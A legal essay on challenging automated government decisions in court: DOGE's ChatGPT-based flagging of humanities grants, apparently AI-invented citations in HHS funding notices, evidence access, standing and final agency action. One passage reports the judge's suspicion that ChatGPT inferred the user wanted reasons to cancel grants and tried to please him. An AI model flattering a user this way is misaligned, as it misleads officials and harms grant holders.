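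The agency's best reply is that courts judge reasons regardless of who drafted them. Officials have always signed letters written by junior staff. Similarly, if an official reads the grant file and agrees with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote, the reason becomes the official's own. This argument seems right as long as someone has read the file.

Judges test the agency's reasons against the administrative record. The APA requires them to review "the whole record", which courts understand as everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. An official may see only a finished list after someone else chose the data, wrote the prompt and threw away earlier attempts. The prompt and the answers should still count as part of the record if they shaped the list, because the official considered them indirectly. An agency that kept no copy may be unable to recreate what happened, since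 the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day and companies retire old models.

The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived. Officials may have political motives they don't mention, but the reason they give the court cannot be a pretext.

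AI makes it easier for officials to give pretexts for their decisions. An official who had already decided to cancel a thousand grants once had to write a thousand reasons or admit to having none. A chatbot can now write them in an afternoon. But a saved prompt is unusually good evidence of what the official was trying to do.

### How DOGE selected the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, archives, museums and documentaries. Outside experts assess applications, a council of 26 private citizens makes recommendations, and the chair decides. NEH rarely took back a grant. One senior official could recall only "a couple" of cases in about twenty years, and in those the recipients had broken the terms. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for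 Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon called this the largest mass termination in NEH's history.

After executive orders directed agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", NEH staff first rated every grant made under President Biden as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to those subjects. On 12 March, two DOGE staff members in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience in government or in administering grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

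Fox then returned to the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Asking for the verdict first was also a problem, because a language model writes its answer in order. Unless ChatGPT worked through the question beforehand, the explanation could not have influenced the verdict.

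McMahon's opinion includes these examples of grants that ChatGPT connected to DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation, in summary |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
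| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Shows the industry's influence on local officials |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | Improves the well-being of students preparing for health careers |

The judge chose striking examples, so we cannot estimate from them how often ChatGPT was wrong. She suspected that ChatGPT had inferred Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had tried to please him. That is possible, but the wording of Fox's question may be enough to explain the answers. He had asked whether each project related "at all", and nearly every humanities project relates in some way to culture, history or identity.

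Some of ChatGPT's answers were what DOGE wanted. For example, it flagged a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, and Fox testified that he agreed with the flag because the film was about "marginalized female voices".

Nobody told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he emailed Fox, relying on them to argue that DOGE should spare any grant whose "DEI Rationale" showed no DEI component. He conceded, "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the explanations, he agreed that several made no sense.

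DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. One version said NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It also accused recipients of materially failing to comply with their grant terms, although nobody had checked. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE kept only about 40 of the Biden-era grants, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

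### How the ChatGPT evidence reached the court

Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and a group of individual grant holders followed on 12 May. McMahon granted a preliminary injunction that year because the terminations probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She did not yet know about ChatGPT's role and had little information about DOGE's. On that evidence, she found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their separate claim that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants.

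The government then filed 27 documents, all from NEH, as the administrative record. None identified the criteria for choosing grants, the people who applied those criteria, or any use of keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

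The government produced about 3,700 more documents and a list of others it was withholding as privileged. The documents and testimony revealed the prompt, the spreadsheets and the exchanges with McDonald. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

On 6 March 2026, the plaintiffs asked for judgment without a trial, relying on evidence from discovery, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). They won two months later, including on the claim about DOGE's authority.

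The evidence therefore mattered more to the claim about authority than to the free-speech claim. The plaintiffs had already obtained a free-speech injunction without it, because the administration was openly hostile to DEI. The claim about authority depended on showing who had really made the decisions, and outsiders could hardly have proved that without the evidence, because the letters carried McDonald's name.

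### What the judge decided about ChatGPT

McMahon's ruling of 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*, found the terminations unlawful on three grounds.

The first was free speech. The government can choose its message when it speaks for itself, but McMahon found that NEH grants pay for the expression of private scholars and institutions, so officials could not withdraw the money over a viewpoint they disliked. The government cited *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on using federal family-planning funds for abortion counselling. McMahon replied that Congress itself had limited the use of those funds, whereas it had told NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity.

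ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government's case either. DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants because it perceived a connection to DEI, and the judge held that this perception was what counted. The Albany house therefore had the same protection as the Holocaust documentary, even though it had no real connection to DEI.

She also held that the terminations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The plaintiffs had alleged that DOGE used criteria tied to race and gender. She held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given NEH's chair the power to make its funding decisions.

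The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files citations invented by a chatbot and then blames the chatbot.

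This is surely right when the official puts the forbidden criterion in the prompt. A neutral prompt would be harder to challenge. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to list the least valuable grants, and it marks down projects about women without the official noticing. The Constitution's equal-protection guarantee generally requires proof of discriminatory intent, and the official may have had none. The duty to give reasons would help the grant holders more, because they could win by showing that nobody at the agency could explain the ranking.

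But McMahon did not rule on the APA claims. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether a district court can hear APA claims about cancelled grants, and the Authors Guild plaintiffs acknowledged that those orders appeared to bar theirs. Since the plaintiffs could get the same relief on constitutional grounds, she decided to wait for the Supreme Court.

If a court applied *State Farm* to these facts, the terminations would probably fail. DOGE ignored the applications, which were the most relevant data. It used a criterion that nobody had defined, and several explanations had no rational connection to it. DOGE also appears not to have considered people who had taken unpaid leave or turned down other work because of their grants. A court might well accept the same software from an agency that defined its criterion, tested the tool on a sample and had staff check each flagged file.

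The lack of an APA ruling matters because the other grounds may not help in an ordinary case. A charity running a medical clinic would have trouble arguing that its grant funded private expression. It could not argue that DOGE lacked authority if the agency's own official had cancelled the grant. McMahon's ruling also does not bind other judges, and any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

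### Studies that appear not to exist

A second 2026 ruling did apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to documents that appeared to contain AI errors. Since 2010, Congress has funded local programs to prevent teenage pregnancy and has reserved most of the money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. In June 2026 HHS announced new funding terms that required abstinence education and what it called "body literacy". Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two nonprofits sued in July.

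In October 2025 another judge had set aside an earlier version of the HHS policy, partly because the department had given no reasoned explanation for it. In a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the new policy likely to be arbitrary as well. HHS had not rebutted the plaintiffs' evidence that abstinence-only programs generally do not reduce teenage pregnancy, and it had acknowledged in its own funding notices that there was almost no evidence for body literacy.

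Cooper also criticised the notices for citing studies that seemed not to exist or did not support the claims they were cited for. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Two of seven cited articles appeared to be invented and three were missing from the journals named, according to a press account quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

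The judge inferred the use of AI from the kind of mistake. He was ruling early in the case, without a full administrative record, and warned that his conclusions were tentative. He didn't need to know who had used which program, because an agency that relies on a nonexistent study has failed to examine the relevant data, whether a chatbot or a careless employee invented it. The policy also had other weaknesses, so it might have failed even without the false citations.

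*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy while the case continues. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants because he was unsure that his court had the power to restore them.

The plaintiffs got this order 36 days after suing. In the humanities case, more than seven months passed before the judge even ordered the government to complete its record. One reason for the difference is that anyone with access to a library database can check a published citation, while the humanities grant holders had no comparable way to check a private spreadsheet.

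### Learning about the AI without a court order

The humanities grant holders almost certainly could not have proved DOGE's use of ChatGPT without discovery or a leak. The letters did not mention it, and the acting chair did not know about it. The government's public inventories of AI uses leave out AI that agencies deployed through DOGE. Some NEH staff told grant holders that DOGE had cancelled their awards, but those staff had not known it was happening and could not describe the method.

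A grant holder could have requested records under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to ask a federal agency for its records. The government maintains that DOGE only advises the president and is therefore not an agency covered by the act. In 2025 the Supreme Court restricted discovery in a lawsuit testing that position. It ruled that the trial judge went too far in ordering the government to disclose what DOGE had recommended and whether agencies had followed the advice. But McMahon used the government's own description of DOGE as purely advisory to show that DOGE had no power to cancel grants.

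The act covers NEH, so a request for its copies of the spreadsheets might have worked eventually. Agencies are supposed to respond within 20 working days, but many take far longer. The explanations in the spreadsheets would have looked odd, but a grant holder would have had to guess that a chatbot wrote them. McDonald had read them without realising it.

The presumption of regularity puts challengers at a disadvantage even in a lawsuit. Courts assume that officials did their jobs properly and that the record an agency files is complete, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. They are especially reluctant to let a challenger question officials about how they reached a decision. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), if the agency made formal findings, the challenger must generally make a strong showing of bad faith first.

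Courts have good reason for the presumption, because agencies make millions of decisions and officials would have little time for anything else if every disappointed applicant could question them under oath. The presumption works less well when a challenger cannot show that documents are hidden without first seeing them. In the humanities case, the first record was so thin that the judge could see something was missing. An agency could avoid raising that suspicion by filing a chatbot-written paragraph of reasons for every grant. The record would then look complete, and a judge might have no reason to ask how the agency produced it.

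Another obstacle is the deliberative-process privilege, which protects advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. An official's conversation with a chatbot about which grants to cut could qualify, since it explores options before the decision. The case for secrecy is weaker than it is for a memo between officials, because only the official typing the questions might become less frank if the conversation were published.

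The privilege has limits that could help a challenger. Under *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), an agency cannot use it to withhold reasoning it has expressly adopted as the basis for its decision. If officials copy a chatbot's explanation into the final decision, they will have difficulty calling that explanation a draft. The D.C. Circuit has also held that the privilege does not apply when a lawsuit turns on the government's intent. That gives grant holders a reason to add a discrimination claim to an APA claim if they have grounds for one.

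Whether a challenger learns that a set of chatbot exchanges exists may also depend on the court. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that deliberative documents are generally not part of the administrative record, so an agency need not list the ones it leaves out. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, refused to excuse the government from providing such a list in *In re Nielsen* (2017).

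Trade secrets are a barrier mainly when a company built the tool. Companies sometimes refuse to disclose how a score works because competitors could copy it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, although the developer would not reveal how the software weighed its inputs. But in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered a developer of DNA software to let the defence examine its source code under a confidentiality order. These were criminal cases, but a court reviewing an automated benefit cut could use the same kind of order, as the Idaho judge suggested for the assessor's scoring booklet.

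Companies have stronger protection against requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a dispute about supermarkets' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court held that this exemption does not require a business to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. A vendor's scoring formula is probably exempt if the vendor normally keeps it private and the agency promised to do the same.

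In the dispute over ChatGPT, the plaintiffs needed to know what Fox had asked, what answers he received and what he did with them. The government held all of that information, and the dispute involved no trade secrets of this kind. OpenAI's source code would have added very little. For general chatbots, poor record-keeping is probably a bigger obstacle than commercial secrecy, since using AI does not automatically create a federal record.

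### Whether access to evidence decides cases

In one dataset, access to evidence appears to make a large difference to whether challengers succeed. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, covering benefits, jobs, housing, credit, policing and other areas. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 where they had none.

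Stewart argues that people challenging automated decisions need evidence more than explanations. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows why she was refused but cannot check whether the score is right. In the data, four challengers received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes, and there are good reasons for caution. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, strong cases are more likely to reach discovery, and defendants often settle once damaging documents come out. One person did all the coding, but recoded 50 cases two weeks later and got mostly the same results.

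The coding has more serious problems. The summary table gives 28 disputes without access, but the case lists contain 38. Counting from the lists gives one success in 14 finished disputes. In disputes involving Redfin, LinkedIn and Macy's, the lists record three losing challengers as having had no evidence, but Stewart's text describes them as having had some.

Several entries also conflict with the court decisions:

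- **Platform cases.** Stewart codes six lawsuits against online platforms as having full access to evidence, and uses them to argue that legal immunity can defeat even a well-documented claim. Courts dismissed all six on the complaint, before any discovery into the algorithms.
- ***People v. Wakefield*.** The dataset records this as a success with full access to the source code of DNA software. New York's highest court in fact upheld the conviction in 2022, although the defence had never seen the code.
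- **Indiana's automated welfare system.** The dataset lists a failed challenge from 2012, without access. This seems to be *Perdue v. Gargano*, in which the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state's denial notices violated due process.
- ***Cahoo*.** The dataset lists this Michigan unemployment case as ongoing in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit had granted immunity to the last two officials in 2023.

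Correcting the errors in the platform cases would widen the gap between challengers with and without evidence, while correcting the Indiana case would narrow it. Some outcomes also had little to do with access to evidence. Of the 13 listed losses by challengers without access, three were claims by drivers that courts sent to private arbitration, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. The Arkansas home-care claimants, who are recorded in the dataset as having full access, won because the state had not properly announced its new rule.

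The pattern is believable, but the percentages are not a reliable estimate of how much access helps. The humanities case is better evidence, because the same judge considered the same claim about DOGE's authority before and after discovery and reached opposite conclusions. But it is a single case, and the lawyers' arguments had also developed in the meantime.

Stewart proposes a right to test the software without filing a lawsuit. A person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see whether the result changed. This would work well for a benefit formula, because a disabled man whose care hours fell could change one answer at a time until he found the one that caused the drop. It would have helped the humanities grant holders less, because they did not know there was software to test.

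## Who may sue

A person whose grant or benefit an agency has cancelled usually has standing to sue in federal court because she has lost money. Automated cuts also affect people whose loss lies in the future or is harder to describe, such as someone whom software has flagged for investigation, someone whose records officials have entered into a new system, or someone whose clinic has lost half its staff. To have standing, they must show that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably redress it.

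The standing requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Justice Antonin Scalia summarized it as the question "What's it to you?", meaning that the plaintiff must have a personal stake in the dispute.

### How standing differs from a good claim

A judge deciding standing assumes that the plaintiff is right about the law. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, used the example of a psychiatrist in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). The psychiatrist gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it, although the psychiatrist has no authority to share it. The patient has standing even if the psychiatrist argues that he did have authority, because that argument disputes her claim and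 the judge considers it later.

Standing is also separate from a statutory right to sue. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court gave the example of a factory that illegally pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but an unharmed resident of Hawaii cannot, even if Congress passes a law promising damages to both. In *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (D.D.C. 2026), unions had standing to challenge the sharing of their members' records, but they had to rely on the APA because the Privacy Act lets only individuals sue.

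A plaintiff's burden of proving standing grows as a case proceeds. Plausible allegations are enough at first, but a final judgment requires evidence. The plaintiff also needs standing for each claim and each remedy, so an injury that supports damages may not support an injunction.

### People who have lost money

A cut of even a few dollars is a concrete injury. The government usually can't defeat standing by arguing that an official working without the software would have made the same cut. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that people harmed by an agency's decision can generally challenge its legal basis even if the agency might lawfully reach the same result after reconsidering. A woman whose disability payments stopped after a model misread her file therefore doesn't have to prove, in order to sue, that a human examiner would have kept paying her.

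A claimant who wants an order governing the agency's future conduct needs a continuing or threatened injury. Someone whose payments the agency has already restored may have to show that another unlawful cut is likely. This requirement can matter a great deal in a federal case because the Administrative Procedure Act does not offer damages for the earlier loss.

### People flagged but not yet cut

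*TransUnion* is the leading case on people whom software has wrongly labelled. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold an extra service that compared consumers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, although TransUnion could have checked dates of birth. In 2011 a Nissan dealership refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after his credit report showed a match.

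Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, mainly claiming that the company had failed to use reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of them lacked standing to sue in federal court. Only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to potential creditors during the seven months covered by the case had standing to bring the main claim.

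The Supreme Court asked whether each injury closely resembled one that American courts had traditionally recognised. Telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which requires the defendant to communicate the statement to someone else. TransUnion kept false alerts about the other 6,332 people in its internal files. The Court compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

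The plaintiffs whose reports had not been sent out also argued that TransUnion might have sent them at any time. The majority replied that a risk of imminent and substantial harm can justify an injunction, but risk alone does not justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who gets home safely after a reckless driver swerves behind her, and who therefore has no injury to sue over. It also said the plaintiffs had not proved that anyone was likely to request their reports, or even that they themselves knew about the alerts.

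Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that courts had long let people sue over violations of their own legal rights without proof of further harm. In his view, a plaintiff needed to show more only when the defendant had violated a duty owed to the public as a whole. He noted that TransUnion had sent out nearly 25% of the class's reports in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if 25% was not. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

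The dissenters have the better argument about the size of the risk, but the majority's position is stronger on damages, because by the time of trial one can often find out whether the harm occurred.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court compared misleading credit files that were never sent to third parties to a defamatory letter left in a drawer. The comparison fits a government fraud score even better in some ways, because the agency that calculates the score is often the only one that uses it. The Court also observed that many American courts did not traditionally treat disclosures within a company as publication. A benefit recipient whom software has secretly ranked as high-risk would therefore struggle to show an injury. She has a stronger claim to standing once the agency threatens to act on the score. Michigan's unemployment system, for example, sent people findings of fraud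 along with demands for repayment, so they faced an imminent loss.

*TransUnion* therefore tends to delay claims about automated flags more than it defeats them. Most people learn of a flag only when the agency acts on it, and by then they have standing. But the delay means that nobody can sue to have faulty software fixed until it has hurt someone. Some people may also never connect a harm, such as months of extra checks on an application, to the flag that caused it.

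Thomas pointed out that state courts do not have to follow Article III and could still hear such claims. That may help people flagged by a company or a state agency, but the federal government can generally move a suit against it into federal court.

### People whose records officials shared

In early 2025, several agencies gave DOGE staff access to databases of personal information. Unions and other groups sued to block the access, and courts had to decide whether letting an unauthorised official see someone's records is an injury in itself.

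The groups relied on associational standing. An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone, the case relates to the association's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part. The Authors Guild used this route in the humanities grants case. The Guild did not claim that it had ever received a grant from the agency, but some of its members had lost theirs.

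The unions in *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* lost their first request for an emergency order because they had no evidence that any member would be harmed. They later filed statements from members whose medical details were in Medicare systems, and from others who had claimed unemployment insurance. One union stated that the department employed 5,000 of its members and held their personal information. By then the government had confirmed that DOGE staff had used some of these systems.

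In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that this injury was enough for the unions to sue. The judge compared it to two older wrongs, intrusion upon seclusion (highly offensive prying into private affairs) and breach of confidence. The government argued that DOGE staff were agency employees and so entitled to see the records, but the judge treated that as a dispute about whether the unions' claim was correct, not whether they could bring it.

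The Fourth Circuit had taken the opposite view in 2025. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, a panel wrote that a similar group of plaintiffs "seemingly lack standing". It reasoned that intrusion upon seclusion concerns targeted snooping, whereas each plaintiff's information was one row in databases with millions of rows.

In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit rejected that reasoning in the Social Security case, which three organisations had brought on behalf of about seven million members. Nine of the fifteen judges found standing. The court saw no reason why invading the privacy of millions of people should be more acceptable than invading the privacy of one. It also held that the victim need not know about the intrusion, and compared this to trespassing on land while the owner is away. It distinguished *TransUnion*, reasoning that defamation, unlike intrusion, requires publication.

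Standing rules produce an odd result for automated decisions. If unauthorised staff go through a woman's medical file and their software then wrongly marks her as a likely fraudster, she may have standing to sue over the intrusion but not over the false conclusion.

The plaintiffs in the Social Security case still lost their injunction, by a different nine-to-six majority. The lead opinion held that they had not shown irreparable harm, because they might later obtain damages under the Privacy Act or an order to delete the data. After the appeal hearing, the government admitted that DOGE had shared Social Security data through an unauthorised outside server. It also admitted that DOGE staff may have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The appeals court could not consider these admissions, but it said the trial judge could.

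That case is continuing. In *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026), an order of 26 June, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to rescind or suspend its April order. In *Bessent*, the Fourth Circuit denied the plaintiffs a rehearing and its decision against them took effect, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026), although the panel's reasoning on standing is no longer law. In the Labor Department case, the judge rejected the claim that DOGE had acted with no legal authority, and found that he could not decide the APA claims because facts were in dispute.

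### People who relied on dismissed staff

Plaintiffs have had much less success when they complain that an agency has too few staff left to do its work. In February 2025 the government began dismissing thousands of probationary employees, mostly recent hires with limited job protection. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ordered six agencies to reinstate about 16,000 of them. The Congressional Research Service's *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025) reports that he did so on behalf of nine nonprofit organisations among the plaintiffs.

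The nonprofits argued that their members used services the dismissed staff had provided. The government ridiculed this argument in its *Reply in Support of Application to Stay the Injunction* (2025). It said Alsup had ordered mass reinstatement because some members might benefit if an unspecified fraction of the employees processed disaster relief, monitored natural resources or protected recreational fishing.

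On 8 April 2025, in *OPM v. AFGE*, the Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order with only a few sentences of reasoning. It called the nonprofits' allegations "presently insufficient" and cited *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), which had rejected standing based on a speculative chain of events. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would not have decided the question in an emergency application, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would also have left the order in place. The word "presently" suggests that better evidence might have made a difference, but the Court did not explain what was missing.

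The case also included unions, whose members had lost their jobs and so had a clearer injury than the nonprofits. Alsup had not relied on the unions' claims because he thought he probably lacked the power to hear them, according to the ABA Journal's *Nonprofits that challenged mass firings didn't have standing, Supreme Court says*. The Supreme Court did not address those claims, so its order does not prevent unions from suing for dismissed members. The obstacle for unions is the separate system that Congress created for federal employees' appeals.

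The humanities litigation divided in a similar way. In July 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants held by the Authors Guild's members and other individuals. But she dismissed the scholarly associations' broader claims about the dismantling of the agency, partly for lack of standing. It is much harder to show that a smaller agency will harm a scholar who might apply in future than to show the loss from a cancelled grant, especially as the agency had typically funded only about 16% of applicants.

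Organisations can also sue over injuries to their own activities, but they cannot create an injury by choosing to respond to a policy. The Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against government actions. Losing its own grant gives a charity standing, but hiring someone to monitor an agency's new layoff software probably does not.

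Someone who depends on a public service would do best to identify a specific loss. For example, a veteran could show that a clinic cancelled his appointment because it no longer had a cardiologist. That would establish an injury, but he would still need to show that the unlawful dismissals caused it and that reinstating staff would get him an appointment. The agency could reply that the cardiologist had planned to leave anyway, or that it would assign returning doctors elsewhere.

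People in benefit programs have the easier option of challenging the resulting denial. The Missouri applicants who could not get through to an understaffed call centre had standing because the state had refused them food benefits. There is no such denial when a cut means an agency inspects fewer workplaces or answers questions more slowly. Those losses may be large in total, but each person's share can be too uncertain for a court to recognise.

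### States

State governments have lawyers, money, and records that can show what federal cuts have cost them. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the same wave of dismissals in March 2025. By then the government had removed at least 24,000 probationary employees. The states argued that the dismissals were really mass layoffs, for which a federal statute requires agencies to give states 60 days' notice so that the states can help people find new work.

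The states had received no notice, and some had quickly set up websites and phone lines. They alleged that new unemployment claims had risen by 330% in Maryland and 149% in California from the same period a year earlier. A trial judge first ordered the agencies to reinstate the employees nationwide, then limited the order to those living or working in the plaintiff jurisdictions.

In September 2025 a Fourth Circuit panel ruled two to one in *State of Maryland v. USDA* that the states lacked standing. The majority reasoned that money the states had already spent could support a claim for damages but not an injunction, and that lost income tax was too indirect a harm because almost every federal decision affects state budgets. It also said that managing the federal workforce was a federal matter and that states could not sue the federal government simply to protect their citizens.

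The majority also found that the remedy the states sought did not fit their injury. The states had lost information and 60 days to prepare, but they asked the court to keep employees in their jobs until the agencies had followed all the layoff rules, most of which protect employees. The complaint's list of requested orders did not contain the word "notice". The government conceded that the states could have asked for the missing information or for a 60-day pause.

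Judge DeAndrea Gist Benjamin dissented. The majority had relied on *United States v. Texas* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that states could not challenge the government's choices about whom to arrest under immigration law. She replied that those choices were discretionary, whereas Congress had ordered agencies to notify the states. She seems right, since the statute names the states as recipients of the notice and describes how they are to use it. She also argued that an agency must complete other steps in the layoff process before it can work out which states to notify. That would justify ordering those steps, but it is a weaker argument for reinstating employees indefinitely.

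The majority accepted that the dismissals had caused real hardship, and said that the employees were the proper people to challenge them. It acknowledged that none had joined the case because Congress sends federal employees' complaints to an administrative board, where federal regulations let probationary employees appeal only on narrow grounds. The ruling left the challenge to people with fewer legal options than the states had tried to use, though the dismissals may still have been open to effective review.

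States can still sue over their own direct losses. A state university with a cancelled federal grant has the same kind of injury as a charity in that position. A state also has a stronger case if it asks only for what the government owes it under a statute.

### Challenging a system before it harms anyone

Courts in other countries can let groups challenge a risk-scoring system without waiting for it to cut someone's benefits. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from several authorities, including tax and benefit records, and identify people who might be committing fraud. Several civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the Dutch state, and a trade union federation joined them.

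In *NJCM v. the Netherlands* (2020), the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was too opaque and the safeguards were too weak. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the groups that sued could not show how it scored people, and the court treated this secrecy as a reason to rule against the state.

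The groups that challenged SyRI could sue because the Dutch Civil Code allows an association or foundation to bring a case to protect the similar interests of other people, if its founding documents commit it to those interests. They did not need a member whose benefits SyRI had cut. An American court would have dismissed the case at the start if the group had no affected members, and a group with members might not have been able to find out whether the system had flagged any of them.

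There are good reasons for the American rule. It keeps unelected judges from supervising the government at the request of anyone who dislikes a policy, and it gives them real facts to work with. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court also defended the rule by arguing that the executive branch, which answers to voters, should decide how vigorously to enforce the law. That argument is much less convincing when the executive itself is accused of breaking the law.

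The closest American equivalent to the SyRI case would probably be a suit over access to personal records. After the Social Security ruling, people in the Fourth Circuit may be able to challenge a scoring system that gives unauthorised officials access to their records, even if the system has not flagged them. If they win, the agency may have to stop feeding those records into the system. They could not rely on the same injury to challenge the formula's accuracy, because plaintiffs must show standing for each claim.

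It is also unclear whether anyone could sue if only software examined the records. *TransUnion* noted that defamation cases generally require evidence that someone read a document and did not merely process it. An agency could argue that intrusion likewise harms nobody's privacy until an official looks at the result. If courts accepted this, a more fully automated system would be harder to challenge in advance.

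Standing is a minor obstacle for people whose benefits or grants an agency has already cut, and mostly a source of delay for those it has flagged. It is a much greater obstacle for people who depend on a service that has lost its staff, because however long they wait, they may never suffer an injury definite enough to take to court.

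## Which government acts count as reviewable decisions

A person who has clearly been harmed can still lose her case early by challenging the wrong act. An agency usually takes several internal steps before it notifies anyone of an automated benefit cut, and most of those steps are not the "final agency action" that the APA normally requires for judicial review.

The Supreme Court set out the test for final agency action in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making process, so it can't be tentative or intermediate. It must also determine someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

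In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service advised the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, that an irrigation project threatened two species of fish, and recommended minimum water levels in two reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they would get less water. The government argued that the Bureau could ignore the advice, but the Court held that the advice was final because the Bureau would be protected from penalties for harming the fish only if it met the stated conditions.

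Many practical harms fail the second half of the test because they are not legal consequences. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), an oil company asked a court to stop the Federal Trade Commission's case against it before the agency held its own hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expense of defending the case was not a legal consequence. A person whom fraud-detection software selects for an audit is in much the same position, however long the audit takes.

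### Recommendations, the President and DOGE

A list of suggested cuts usually fails the finality test because someone else decides whether to make them. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the government had counted overseas federal employees, mostly military, in their home states, and Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives as a result. The Secretary of Commerce reports the census figures to the President, who sends Congress the number of seats for each state. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary's report was not final, because the President could order corrections and no state gained or lost a seat until he acted.

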